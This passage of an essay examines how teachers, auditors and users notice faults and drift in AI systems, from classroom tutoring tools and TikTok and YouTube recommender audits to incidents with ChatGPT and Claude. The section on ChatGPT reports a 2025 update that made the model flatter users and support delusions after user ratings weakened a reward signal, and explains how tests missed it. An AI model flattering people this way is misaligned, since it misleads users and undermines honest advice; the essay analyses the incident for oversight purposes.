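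Before the tool arrived, the researchers surveyed 133 teachers in the school district. About 78% saw opportunities in it and 70% expected more flexibility in planning. 29% expected more work, 28% expected less and 43% were neutral. Four experienced teachers then used the tool for about three months. They kept a weekly diary rating their workload and their trust in the tool, gave two interviews each, and thought aloud while planning lessons with it.

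Some teachers' reported workload swung from week to week before settling down, and most ended up reporting slightly less work in preparing lessons. Trust rose overall, and rose most among teachers who had started with little. Those larger gains would be unsurprising even if the tool had affected everyone alike, because a teacher who starts near the top of a ten-point scale has little room to rise. de Mooij and colleagues also give no independent measure of how good the suggestions were. We therefore cannot tell from the diaries alone whether the suggestions deserved the added trust or were getting worse as trust rose, which would have been a warning sign.

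The interviews are more useful here because they show how the teachers acted on their trust in the tool. Some expected to monitor it less as they came to rely on it. Others wanted to keep seeing how it reached its suggestions, and one said, "In the end, I'm responsible for their learning process." Two teachers compared the pupils the tool had picked for repetition with those they would have picked themselves. When the tool's choices did not match what teachers had observed, some began to watch it more closely.

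That comparison resembles the cognitive forcing that worked in the laboratory, provided the teacher makes her own list first. But if the lists differ, she learns only that at least one is wrong. The pilot included four teachers, chosen for their expertise, so it can't show how common either habit is, or whether those who checked caught more bad suggestions. De Mooij and colleagues planned to analyse the program's logs to see which suggestions teachers followed, and to add about 20 teachers in a second round.

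### Glasses that show who is stuck

*Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes an experiment that measured where teachers went and what students learned, whereas diaries and workshops record what overseers think they do. Teachers wore Lumilo, mixed-reality glasses that display icons above students' heads while the class works with tutoring software. A red question mark, for example, means a student seems unlikely to master a skill without help from outside the software. Teachers can select a student to see which skills they are struggling with and examples of their recent errors.

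The experiment involved 343 middle-school students in 18 classes, taught by eight teachers who all had at least five years' experience and had used AI tutors before. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher's classes to one of three conditions: the teacher wore no glasses, a reduced version that let her view a student's screen from across the room but gave no alerts, or the full version. Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, worked for two lessons with a tutoring program called Lynnette, and took another test. The analysis covers the 286 students who were present throughout.

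Students learned more when their teacher had the full version than in either other condition. The reduced version produced part of the gain. BOLD's *Augmented reality smart glasses to boost learning in the classroom* reports that the researchers attribute that part mainly to changes in students' behaviour, such as less cheating, rather than to how teachers spent their time.

Students who had scored low on the first test benefited, while high scorers were unaffected. Teachers with the full glasses also spent much more of their time with low scorers. In the other two conditions, students who started ahead tended to gain more from the software, and the alerts weakened that pattern. In pilot lessons before the experiment, teachers stayed with a student for only about 24 seconds at a time, often just asking what the next step should be.

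Without the glasses, teachers were not good at finding these students. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven (2019), in *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity*, report an earlier study of four teachers in seven classes. All four said they tried to spend most of their time with students they expected to struggle. The researchers recorded where the teachers went and found no significant relationship between the time they spent with a student and either the student's first test score or how much the student learned. A survey would have recorded only what the teachers intended, which is a reason to be careful with the self-reports from Germany and the Netherlands.

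The glasses helped teachers see students' difficulties, a result based on test scores and measured positions rather than opinions. Eighteen classes and two lessons are a narrow basis for predicting the benefit over a school year. The experiment also did not test whether teachers found errors in the software.

### Catching the software's mistakes

The evidence that the glasses exposed software errors comes from observations in the 30 classrooms where the researchers used them. In one class, an alert flagged a student for possible hint abuse, which means asking for hints instead of thinking. The teacher found this out of character and went over. The student was colour-blind and could not see the program's feedback, which marked right answers in green and wrong ones in red. The program had recorded the hint requests correctly but attributed them to the wrong cause.

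The teacher needed both the alert and her knowledge of the student to find this. She might not have visited without the alert, and she might have lectured the student about effort if she hadn't known them. In another class, the alert was accurate, as a normally diligent student had been idle for more than five minutes and was playing online games. The teacher asked and learned that the student had gone through a break-up that weekend. The teacher then allowed a day off from maths if needed, a decision that no estimate of algebra skills could have supported.

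Teachers also helped correct the detectors that produce the alerts. Before going into classrooms, the researchers replayed recorded lessons in an empty computer lab while a teacher walked around wearing the glasses. By looking at students' work, teachers found cases where a detector was too sensitive, not sensitive enough, or missed something important. The researchers adjusted the detectors between sessions and sometimes during them. The alert for a struggling student was at first based on a threshold for recent errors. The researchers later extended it to students who avoided hints or who stayed stuck after using them well. By the last two of these sessions, teachers seldom disagreed with the alerts.

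This is a rare case of lay overseers getting an algorithm changed, and it depended on an engineer being present. It shows only that the detectors had come to match the teachers' judgement, which may be wrong. Holstein and colleagues report that teachers in the replays were often tempted to credit their own help when a student's status changed, although the students were recordings and could not respond to it.

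In real classrooms, several teachers became more aware of the tutoring program's limits and were frustrated that they could do little about them. One saw students repeatedly struggle with the same issues while the built-in hints did not seem to help, and wanted the program to learn from what the teacher told each student. Another could not explain why one student had to do twenty problems in a level when a classmate had to do two. These teachers noticed problems but could not find their causes or correct them.

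These cases show that teachers can catch such errors, but not how often they do. Nobody counted the false alerts teachers accepted or the correct ones they dismissed. Teachers will sometimes be wrong when they think hint abuse is out of character for a student.

### What the interface has to show

In each of these cases the teacher knew something the program had no record of, such as how a student usually works or what happened at the weekend. Holstein, Aleven and Rummel, in *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education*, suggest letting teachers and parents add such information to a program's model of a student. They note that researchers have done little work on helping people detect the software's misreadings and feed corrections back. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) describes hypothetical software that would prompt the teacher for help with its estimate of a student,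 for instance by asking whether the student had been distracted in class.

A question like that would help most when the software has some sign that its estimate is doubtful. In the earlier example of the wrong guess rate, the program is 98% sure after three right answers, so it would have no reason to ask. Lumilo's alerts would probably miss this fault too, because they send the teacher to students who make errors or get stuck, and a student whom the program passes too early may have done neither. As the alerts get better at directing her attention, she has less time for students whom the program wrongly rates as doing well.

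Teachers can still notice that a student is struggling despite a reassuring icon if the interface also shows them the student's work. In one lesson that Holstein and colleagues describe, a teacher told a student whose icon was a smiley face that they were still having trouble with equations that have variables on both sides. This is why teachers who helped design the glasses insisted on seeing raw examples of student errors next to the program's conclusions, and they used these examples to second-guess the program.

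Teachers were less interested in mastery estimates. When Holstein and colleagues asked five teachers which superpowers they would like in class, all five wanted to see students' thought processes. Knowing whether students really know something ranked below most other common wishes. Some teachers found the percentages in existing reports hard to act on. In later interviews, teachers asked to be notified only when the data conflicted with what they already believed about a student. A program could do that if it first asked the teacher what she expected, and it might then alert her to a wrong estimate she would not have looked up.

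Other faults do not show up in any one student's work. A teacher moving around the room would not easily see that the same hint is failing in three different classes, or that one student gets ten times as many problems as another, unless the interface shows the cases together. ALA's tutors also could not see its prompt. A dated notice that the prompt had changed, with answers to the same question from before and after, would have let them compare the two versions, which their weekly reading did not.

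## Audits of user controls on YouTube and TikTok

Auditors of recommender systems can make the kind of side-by-side comparison that ALA's tutors lacked. They run accounts that differ in one respect and record what the system recommends to each. This is a counterfactual comparison, which compares what the system did with what it would have done if one thing had been different. The audits described here use it mainly to test the buttons for rejecting unwanted videos.

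### Copied accounts on TikTok

The newest of these audits is *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, by a team at Northeastern University. The researchers ran TikTok's mobile app on simulated Android phones and operated it with sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users. They gave each account an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds.

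The feed adapted quickly. Out of 200 videos, the cooking and betting accounts each got 89 on their topic, and the fitness account got 76. Accounts that skipped everything got 17 videos on cooking and three each on fitness and betting.

The researchers then copied the accounts. When someone watches or skips a video, the app reports this to TikTok's servers. The team recorded these messages, rewrote them so that they appeared to come from a new account, and sent them again. This gave the new account the same viewing history without it having watched anything. As a check, they made four copies of an account that had watched cooking videos and fetched the next 200 videos for each without registering any viewing. They could not statistically distinguish the copies' share of cooking videos from the original's, and all five accounts received far more cooking videos than accounts with no history.

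The team could use copies to change one thing at a time. In a first test on cooking, they ran two copies under each of three rules, for a total of 400 videos per rule.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure does not differ significantly from the share for an account with no history, so the button roughly undid the personalisation. A viewer who wanted no cooking videos might still think the button had failed, since even a new user who skips every video is shown about 17 of them in 200.

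Comparing against the copies that kept watching also helps avoid overstating the button's effect. The cooking account's share was 44.5% in the opening phase. If the copies started near that level, their share fell by about a third even when they kept watching, perhaps because the method cannot copy the 25 videos watched from search. A viewer who compared this week's feed with last week's would have attributed the whole fall to the button.

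The main experiment ran the procedure five times for each topic, making 15 runs, with 200 videos per account in each phase. Accounts using the "Not interested" button watched each video on the topic before rejecting it. Even so, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten of the runs. In the other five, skipping worked about as well.

### When the topic came back

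In the last phase, some accounts began watching their topic again while their twins kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse when the account that had resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

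The button's effect seems to have lasted better, but the relapse counts depend on a strict test. If the twin that kept rejecting the topic saw 10 such videos in 200, the other had to see at least 25 to count as a relapse. Accounts may also have relapsed less on betting because it is rarer on TikTok, so the feed offered them fewer betting videos to resume watching.

Whether a relapse is drift depends on what the person wants. If someone was tired of cooking videos and now enjoys them again, the feed reflects that change. Someone who is trying to give up betting and watches a few betting videos in a weak moment still wants them gone, and a feed that gives more weight to his viewing than to his earlier clicks goes against his wishes. Both people send TikTok the same signals. The company's advice, which the paper quotes, is that the best way to curate the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the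 app". A fixed rule that favours recent behaviour would produce relapses like these without any change to the software.

The user could probably notice the change. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the teacher's checks, he could detect a fall from 30.5% to 16% in about 54 videos, but explaining a change is much harder. Betting videos might return because he watched two last night, because TikTok lets old feedback expire, because a tournament has started, or because the company has altered the algorithm. The researchers could separate the effect of watching from the other causes because they ran each account at the same time as a second account with the same history.

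The last phase did not include an account that began watching the topic with no history of it. The results therefore can't show whether TikTok had retained the old interest through 200 videos of rejection or learned it again from scratch, as it does for a new user.

The sock puppets were also simpler than people. Each had one interest, never liked or shared anything, and did not replace its old topic with a new one. A language model decided which videos were on topic. In a check against human raters, it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the true shares for cooking were probably higher. The researchers do not claim that real users would see the same rates.

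### Two earlier studies of YouTube

Two studies using data from around 2022 reached very different results about YouTube's "Not interested" button. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports an experiment for Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In a control group, it did nothing.

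Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos that YouTube later recommended to the same person. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. Research assistants judged about 44,000 of the 163 million pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest.

Liu and colleagues used 140 sock puppets instead. Each watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. It then spent 40 rounds trying to remove that topic from its recommendations by a single method. The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a playing video, before and after these rounds.

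| Control | Bad recommendations prevented, Mozilla | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45% |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The first figure for disliking is for recommended videos, and the second is for videos the account had already watched. The studies' figures for "Don't recommend channel" are nearly the same, but their figures for "Not interested" differ by a factor of eight.

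Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the sock-puppet samples were small. For each topic and method, Liu and colleagues had five accounts with ten homepage recommendations each, or 50 in total. The button reduced antitheism videos from 21 of 50 to one. The topic did not fade by itself, since its share rose by an average of 32%, though not significantly, in accounts that only refreshed the homepage.

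### Why the results differ

Liu and colleagues measured a topic's share of the homepage, whereas Mozilla measured how often later videos resembled a specific video the user had rejected.

Mozilla's headline percentages also come from an unusual sample. For most of the study, the research assistants judged pairs of videos that Mozilla had selected to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. Tubefilter (2022), a news site about online video, gives the underlying rates as 39% bad recommendations in the control group and 35% with "Not interested". It describes these as shares of participants, but Mozilla's measure counts pairs of videos. Across all pairs, the control group's rate was only about 2.3%, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*.

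Mozilla says that comparisons between the groups are still valid. The direction of the differences is probably right, but a sample that overrepresents bad recommendations can make a percentage reduction look smaller. Suppose the selection multiplied the odds of a bad recommendation by the same factor in every group. The odds are 0.64 (0.39/0.61) in the control group and 0.54 (0.35/0.65) with "Not interested", which is 16% lower. When bad recommendations are rare, as they are across all pairs, a 16% fall in the odds is almost the same as a 16% fall in the rate. The same calculation raises the reduction for "Don't recommend channel" from 43% to about 55%, which would contradict Mozilla's conclusion that even the best control prevents less than half of bad recommendations. The reduction for "Not interested" would still be far below 88%.

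How heavily people used the buttons probably matters more. Liu and colleagues' accounts went through 40 rounds in a few hours, pressing the button whenever the unwanted topic appeared. Only 6,147 of Mozilla's volunteers rejected any videos, and they averaged about five rejections each over up to seven months, on whatever subjects annoyed them. They also presumably had much longer viewing histories than the sock puppets, so each click would have had less influence on their recommendations.

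The volunteers also gave YouTube mixed signals, since a person could reject one video about the war in Ukraine and watch another that evening. Mozilla accepts that later viewing may sometimes justify a similar recommendation. The TikTok relapses show how much renewed viewing can affect recommendations, at least on that platform. Liu and colleagues add that volunteers could still use YouTube's own buttons alongside the extension. If people in the control group did so, the difference between the groups would shrink.

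The 88% figure applies only to the homepage. None of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. They suggest that the video on screen largely determines those recommendations, so viewers who keep watching a topic should expect to see more of it there, whichever controls they have used. Mozilla's results cover both places, and also show the controls to be somewhat more effective on the homepage.

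Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their data cannot show how much each contributes. Mozilla's result probably applies better to someone who clicks the button occasionally and otherwise watches as before. The sock-puppet results show what the same button can do when a user persistently rejects one topic and stops watching it.

### YouTube's objection

YouTube disputed Mozilla's standard for a bad recommendation. According to MIT Technology Review (2022), YouTube spokesperson Elena Hernandez said the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. In a longer version of the statement, published by Mezha.Media, she said the report ignored how YouTube's systems work and that the company could therefore learn little from it. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, the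 company's position is that the tools stop a particular video or channel.

The objection has some merit, because Mozilla based its standard on what it thought users could reasonably expect. Mozilla concedes that one click perhaps should not suppress a whole topic permanently. If "Not interested" is supposed to remove only one video, recommending a similar one a week later is not a fault.

But the sock-puppet results don't fit that description well. "Not interested" removed most of the topic from the homepage, including videos from channels the accounts had never rejected. "Don't recommend channel" worked much more as its name suggests. After accounts used it, rejected channels made up at most 2% of homepage recommendations, while other channels on the same topic still made up 16–24%.

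Mozilla also found that the controls sometimes failed by YouTube's own narrower standard. Videos from the rejected video's channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group, and still made up 0.1% after volunteers asked YouTube not to recommend the channel. Some volunteers may have found the channel through search and watched it again, though Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

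If the company doesn't publish a precise description of what each button does, users and auditors have to choose their own standard for judging whether it works, and the company can then say they chose the wrong one.

### What users believe about the buttons

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. They kept the 274 who passed all the attention checks and weighted the answers by age and sex to represent adult users in the US. They scored each button's effectiveness using only the answers of people who had used it against unwanted recommendations.

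| Control | Knew it existed | Effectiveness, from 1 to 5 | Usage among those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 4.10 | 81% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 3.76 | 54% |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 3.42 | 83% |
| Dislike | 94% | 2.52 | 38% |

The usage column covers people who had also received unwanted recommendations. About 44% of users did not know about "Not interested", the most effective control in the sock-puppet audit. People who had used it rated it below "Don't recommend channel", even though that control removed much less of the topic in the same audit.

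Their ranking may still accurately reflect their experience. They ranked "Don't recommend channel" first and deleting from the history second, the same order Mozilla's experiment found for those two controls. Like Mozilla's volunteers, they had used the buttons on ordinary accounts with mixed signals. Users can also check more easily whether a named channel has gone than whether a topic has become rarer, so they may give the channel control more credit.

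Mozilla surveyed its volunteers about the controls and received 2,757 responses. Its report *'Nothing changed'* states that 39.3% of those who had used the controls felt no effect on their recommendations, 27.6% felt the recommendations had changed, and 23.0% had mixed experiences. The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for studying unwanted recommendations, so they were probably more dissatisfied than most users.

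Mozilla's experiment found a measurable effect for every control. *Does this button work?*, the summary of the project, nevertheless says of people who felt that nothing changed, "They're right." A better explanation is that some of the effects were too small for one person to notice. If 2.3% of a viewer's recommendations resemble a video he has rejected, and "Not interested" reduces that rate by 16%, the higher estimate for that control, the sample-size formula implies that he would have to check nearly 10,000 recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. With an 11% reduction, he would need about 21,000. Nobody keeps such a tally, and the average volunteer received about 25,000 recommendations during the whole study.

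Some volunteers' beliefs about timing also differ from the measurements. Nearly a quarter of those with mixed experiences said that unwanted videos returned after an initial improvement. In Mozilla's data, bad recommendations became less common over time, and the effectiveness of the controls did not change significantly. But an average over thousands of people can hide relapses for some of them. A few volunteers blamed themselves for clicking on a tempting video, which is similar to what the researchers did deliberately on TikTok.

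Mozilla could have used its control group to test such beliefs directly. Members of that group had a button that did nothing, so the share who thought it had improved their recommendations would have been a false-alarm rate. With the same figure from the other groups, the researchers could have calculated how well users tell a working button from a dummy. But Mozilla invited volunteers to complete the survey when they downloaded the extension, before they had much chance to judge its button.

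Making users aware of feedback controls is easier than giving them evidence of whether the controls work. Among volunteers who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, those with Mozilla's visible button gave it 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those who had only YouTube's menus. More feedback gives the recommender more data, but it does not help users see whether the feedback had any effect.

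### Twenty years of Amazon ratings

These audits tested whether a recommender responds when a user rejects something, but not whether it gradually changes what the user wants, as the recommenders in Carroll and colleagues' simulations did. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of such changes in about 51 million public Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to capture how much a user has to do to show that her tastes have changed. For each period, the method calculates her preference score for a category, such as thrillers, by multiplying each rating she gives by how closely the book fits the category and adding up the results. It then sets thresholds two standard deviations above and below her recent average. She counts as having changed her preference when her score rises above the upper threshold and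 later falls below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of her scores in between, so scores of 12, 9 and 7 would give a barrier of 28. More ratings, or higher ones, on the way down mean a higher barrier.

Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades, after allowing for how many books people rated. The estimate is statistically precise, but it is unclear what it measures. People rate books on Amazon largely to help other customers, and the recommender probably learns more from what customers browse and buy. The method also needs many ratings from each person, so the analysis covered only about 50,000 of some 15 million users, nearly all of them unusually active. The early years had few observations, which makes a long-term trend harder to establish.

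Rystrøm concludes that he has no "smoking gun" for manipulation. Even with better data, he would have lacked a comparison, because Amazon's catalogue and customers changed greatly over those 20 years and he had no group of similar readers who had used the shop without its recommendations. A rising barrier could mean that the recommender held people to their old tastes, or that the people who rate many books had changed. He suggests that future studies could use sock puppets, since researchers can control what they do. Sock puppets could show whether a recommender makes a change of interest harder to express, but they have no preferences for it to alter.

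### Comparisons that one user could make

The TikTok researchers compared each account with its twin, and Mozilla compared randomly assigned groups, which were alike on average. Liu and colleagues used accounts that only refreshed the page for comparison. A viewer has no such comparison. To copy his account as the Northeastern team did, he would have to intercept the app's encrypted traffic, work out its data formats and make the app sign forged messages. He could easily open a new account, but it would lack his old account's viewing history.

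He could try a rough comparison within his own feed, using two topics he is tired of that appear about equally often. He could toss a coin to choose one, mark it "Not interested" for two weeks, skip the other, and count how often each appears. If the rejected topic declines much more than the skipped one, the button has probably done something beyond skipping. A change to the whole feed, such as a software update, is less likely to mislead him because it should affect both topics. The test can still go wrong if one topic is suddenly in the news, or if rejecting one also reduces the other because YouTube treats them as similar.

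This would test a button, but it could easily miss drift. If the platform began to give watch time more weight across the whole feed, both topics might rise together and the difference between them would stay the same. Detecting such a shift requires holding the viewer's behaviour constant over time. Sock puppets can do this because their behaviour stays as the researcher set it. Liu and colleagues have published their code, so another team could run the same routine every few months. The team would still have to allow for new videos and changes to the site's layout, but it could rule out changes in the viewer.

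## Case reports: changes that users noticed together

Thousands of users can compare what each of them sees, whereas one viewer cannot copy his account and compare the two feeds. In 2025, many users of ChatGPT and Claude complained that the chatbots had changed, and OpenAI and Anthropic later published accounts of what had gone wrong. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT in a way that pushed it towards pleasing its users, which is drift. Faults in Anthropic's servers had made some of Claude's answers worse. The Claude case still tests whether users notice an unannounced change, even though Claude's goal had stayed the same.

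### Flattery from ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT even supported delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates.

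OpenAI trains its models by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply to a bad business plan 8 points and a flattering reply 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings carry 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If they carry 40%, the flattering reply does, by 7.2 to 6.8. The ranking reverses when the ratings' weight passes one third, so a modest change in the weights can produce an obvious change in behaviour.

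OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other people's. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model to judge how it behaves, said that it "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update based on the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

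Users' approval therefore helped to cause the fault and then to hide it, yet their complaints helped to expose it. An A/B test reports averages, so a minority who disliked the new version would barely have affected the result. After the release, even a tiny minority was a large number of people. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 10,000 had recognised the flattery and written about it, that would have been 50,000 complaints. Time may also have mattered, because users can give a compliment a thumbs-up at first and find it irritating after many repetitions. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

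ChatGPT's users had an advantage over people judging a flattering AI in the laboratory because they could remember how the chatbot had answered the week before. They also noticed the change without being told to look for it, since OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance. But OpenAI says it was watching internal signals as well as user feedback that weekend, so it is unclear how much credit users deserve.

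OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These announcements should help users notice real changes, but may also lead them to see differences that are not there.

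### Worse answers from Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes that summer's complaints to three separate faults, which overlapped.

| Fault | Began | What some users got | Anthropic's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent requests to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model, often for several messages in a row | Fix released from 4 September |
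| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | Text from which the likeliest next word had sometimes dropped out | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes. OpenAI had taken about three days to conclude that its update was a mistake.

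Much of the difference is probably due to how many people each fault reached. OpenAI gave its update to everyone, whereas Anthropic's routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. As an invented example, suppose that people complain about 2% of ordinary answers and 10% of misrouted ones. Complaints would then rise from 2% of all answers to 2.06%, and only about one complaint in 26 would concern a misrouted answer. By the sample-size formula used earlier, roughly 300,000 answers would be enough to tell the two overall rates apart if the ordinary rate stayed constant. But the ordinary rate must vary by more than 0.06 percentage points from week to week, as new customers arrive or people try harder tasks. Anthropic says that the early reports were difficult to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

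On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. At the same invented rates, complaints would rise to 3.3% of answers, and about half would concern misrouted requests. Anthropic saw a spike in complaints on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them with the traffic change.

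Users' reports also contradicted one another. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The system then tended to send their next messages to the same server, so some users repeatedly got bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. Users could therefore honestly disagree about whether Claude had got worse.

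Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish a test task correctly. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

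Users' reports helped once the company was investigating. After rolling back the faulty code for its Haiku 3.5 model, the company noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and it rolled back the code there too. At least some users had therefore noticed a real change that the evaluations had missed, although nobody knows how many of the August complaints came from people whose answers were unaffected.

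### How users test a system together

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) name the process in which people find and investigate an algorithm's faults while using it. They divide it into four phases, which need not occur in order. Someone notices a problem, tells others, and tests possible explanations with them. Ideally, the company corrects the problem.

Their main example began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted screenshots on Twitter to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures for previews, and the preview of his screenshot showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He posted the picture again with the two men's positions swapped, and the preview still showed him.

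Other users joined in. One put the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, the user swapped it with Obama's blue one and got McConnell again. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. These are counterfactual comparisons like those professional auditors make, and the users needed only a picture editor and a Twitter account to make them.

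Twitter had said that it tested the algorithm for bias before using it. It now apologised and explained that the software picked the part of a picture that people were most likely to look at. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter dropped the algorithm in May 2021, and that researchers later measured its unequal effects on racial and gender groups in a more systematic test. The users had caught a proxy, the place people were most likely to look, that gave results its overseers did not want. This was not a case of drift, since nothing suggests that the cropping had recently changed.

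Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that one example can establish from those that require a comparison. Guests on the hotel site Booking.com found that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question still produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. A single review was enough to show this, and anyone could repeat the test. One example is also enough to establish that Claude put a stray Thai word in an English answer. The cropping bias required comparisons because the algorithm had to select someone, so one preview showing a white face would have proved little.

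### Many voices and few testers

Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets about the Twitter case and three others to see how people divided the work. ImageNet Roulette was an art project that labelled people's photographs, often offensively, to expose biases in a well-known set of training images. Portrait AI was an app that redrew photographs as 18th-century paintings and tended to make people of colour look white. Some customers of the Apple Card, a credit card, alleged that it gave women lower limits than men. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest.

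| What the tweet did | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an explanation or a test | 6% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Supplied evidence | 10% | 52% | 73% | 4% |
| Spread news or drew people in | 5% | 31% | 18% | 85% |
| Put the case in a wider context | 8% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Reacted emotionally | 69% | 13% | 8% | 0.3% |

In the Twitter case, 94% of the 10,160 participants posted only once, and most tweets were reactions. The investigation could still succeed because one good test, such as swapping the ties, was useful to everybody who read about it. Li and colleagues argue that the reactions mattered too, since they probably drew the attention of journalists and the company. But the discussion was scattered over 883 separate conversations, so people could easily repeat a test without knowing that someone had already done it.

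The high share of evidence for Portrait AI is misleading, because many people were just sharing their portraits. Some users did point out the racial bias in May 2020. The developer added an apology to the app's description and promised a fix, but had not delivered it when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. The case attracted few news articles and no celebrities. In the Apple Card case, by contrast, the ten people whose tweets got the most likes and retweets all had more than 1,000 followers. A teacher who notices a fault in her school's tutoring program is unlikely to have that many followers.

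### Tools for lay auditors

Researchers have tried to make such investigations less dependent on luck. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes IndieLabel, a web tool that lets ordinary people audit Perspective API, software that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as the New York Times use these scores to help moderate comments.

An auditor first rates about 20 comments from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the whole range, with extra comments near the boundary between toxic and acceptable. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model of her judgement and predicts her ratings for a much larger collection. She then picks a topic, or makes one from a list of words, and sees a chart of where Perspective API's ratings match her predicted ratings and where they differ. She can read the comments behind the chart, select examples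 and add notes for a report to the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

Seventeen people without technical training tried it. Working independently, they found the same kinds of problems that experts had found in earlier audits of Perspective API. They also raised issues that the experts had not, such as that the software flagged too many comments about race or sexual assault, and flagged slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed. The auditors disagreed on some topics. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it removed in every case.

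IndieLabel partly relieves a lay overseer's shortage of data, because she gives 20 ratings instead of thousands. Some apparent disagreements will be the tool's mistakes about her views, so she has reason to read the comments before reporting them. The tool could also help with drift, although the trial did not test this. If she kept her ratings and reran the audit after each update, she would be comparing each new version with the same standard. However, her own sense of what is toxic might have changed in the meantime, as the tastes of Carroll and colleagues' simulated users did.

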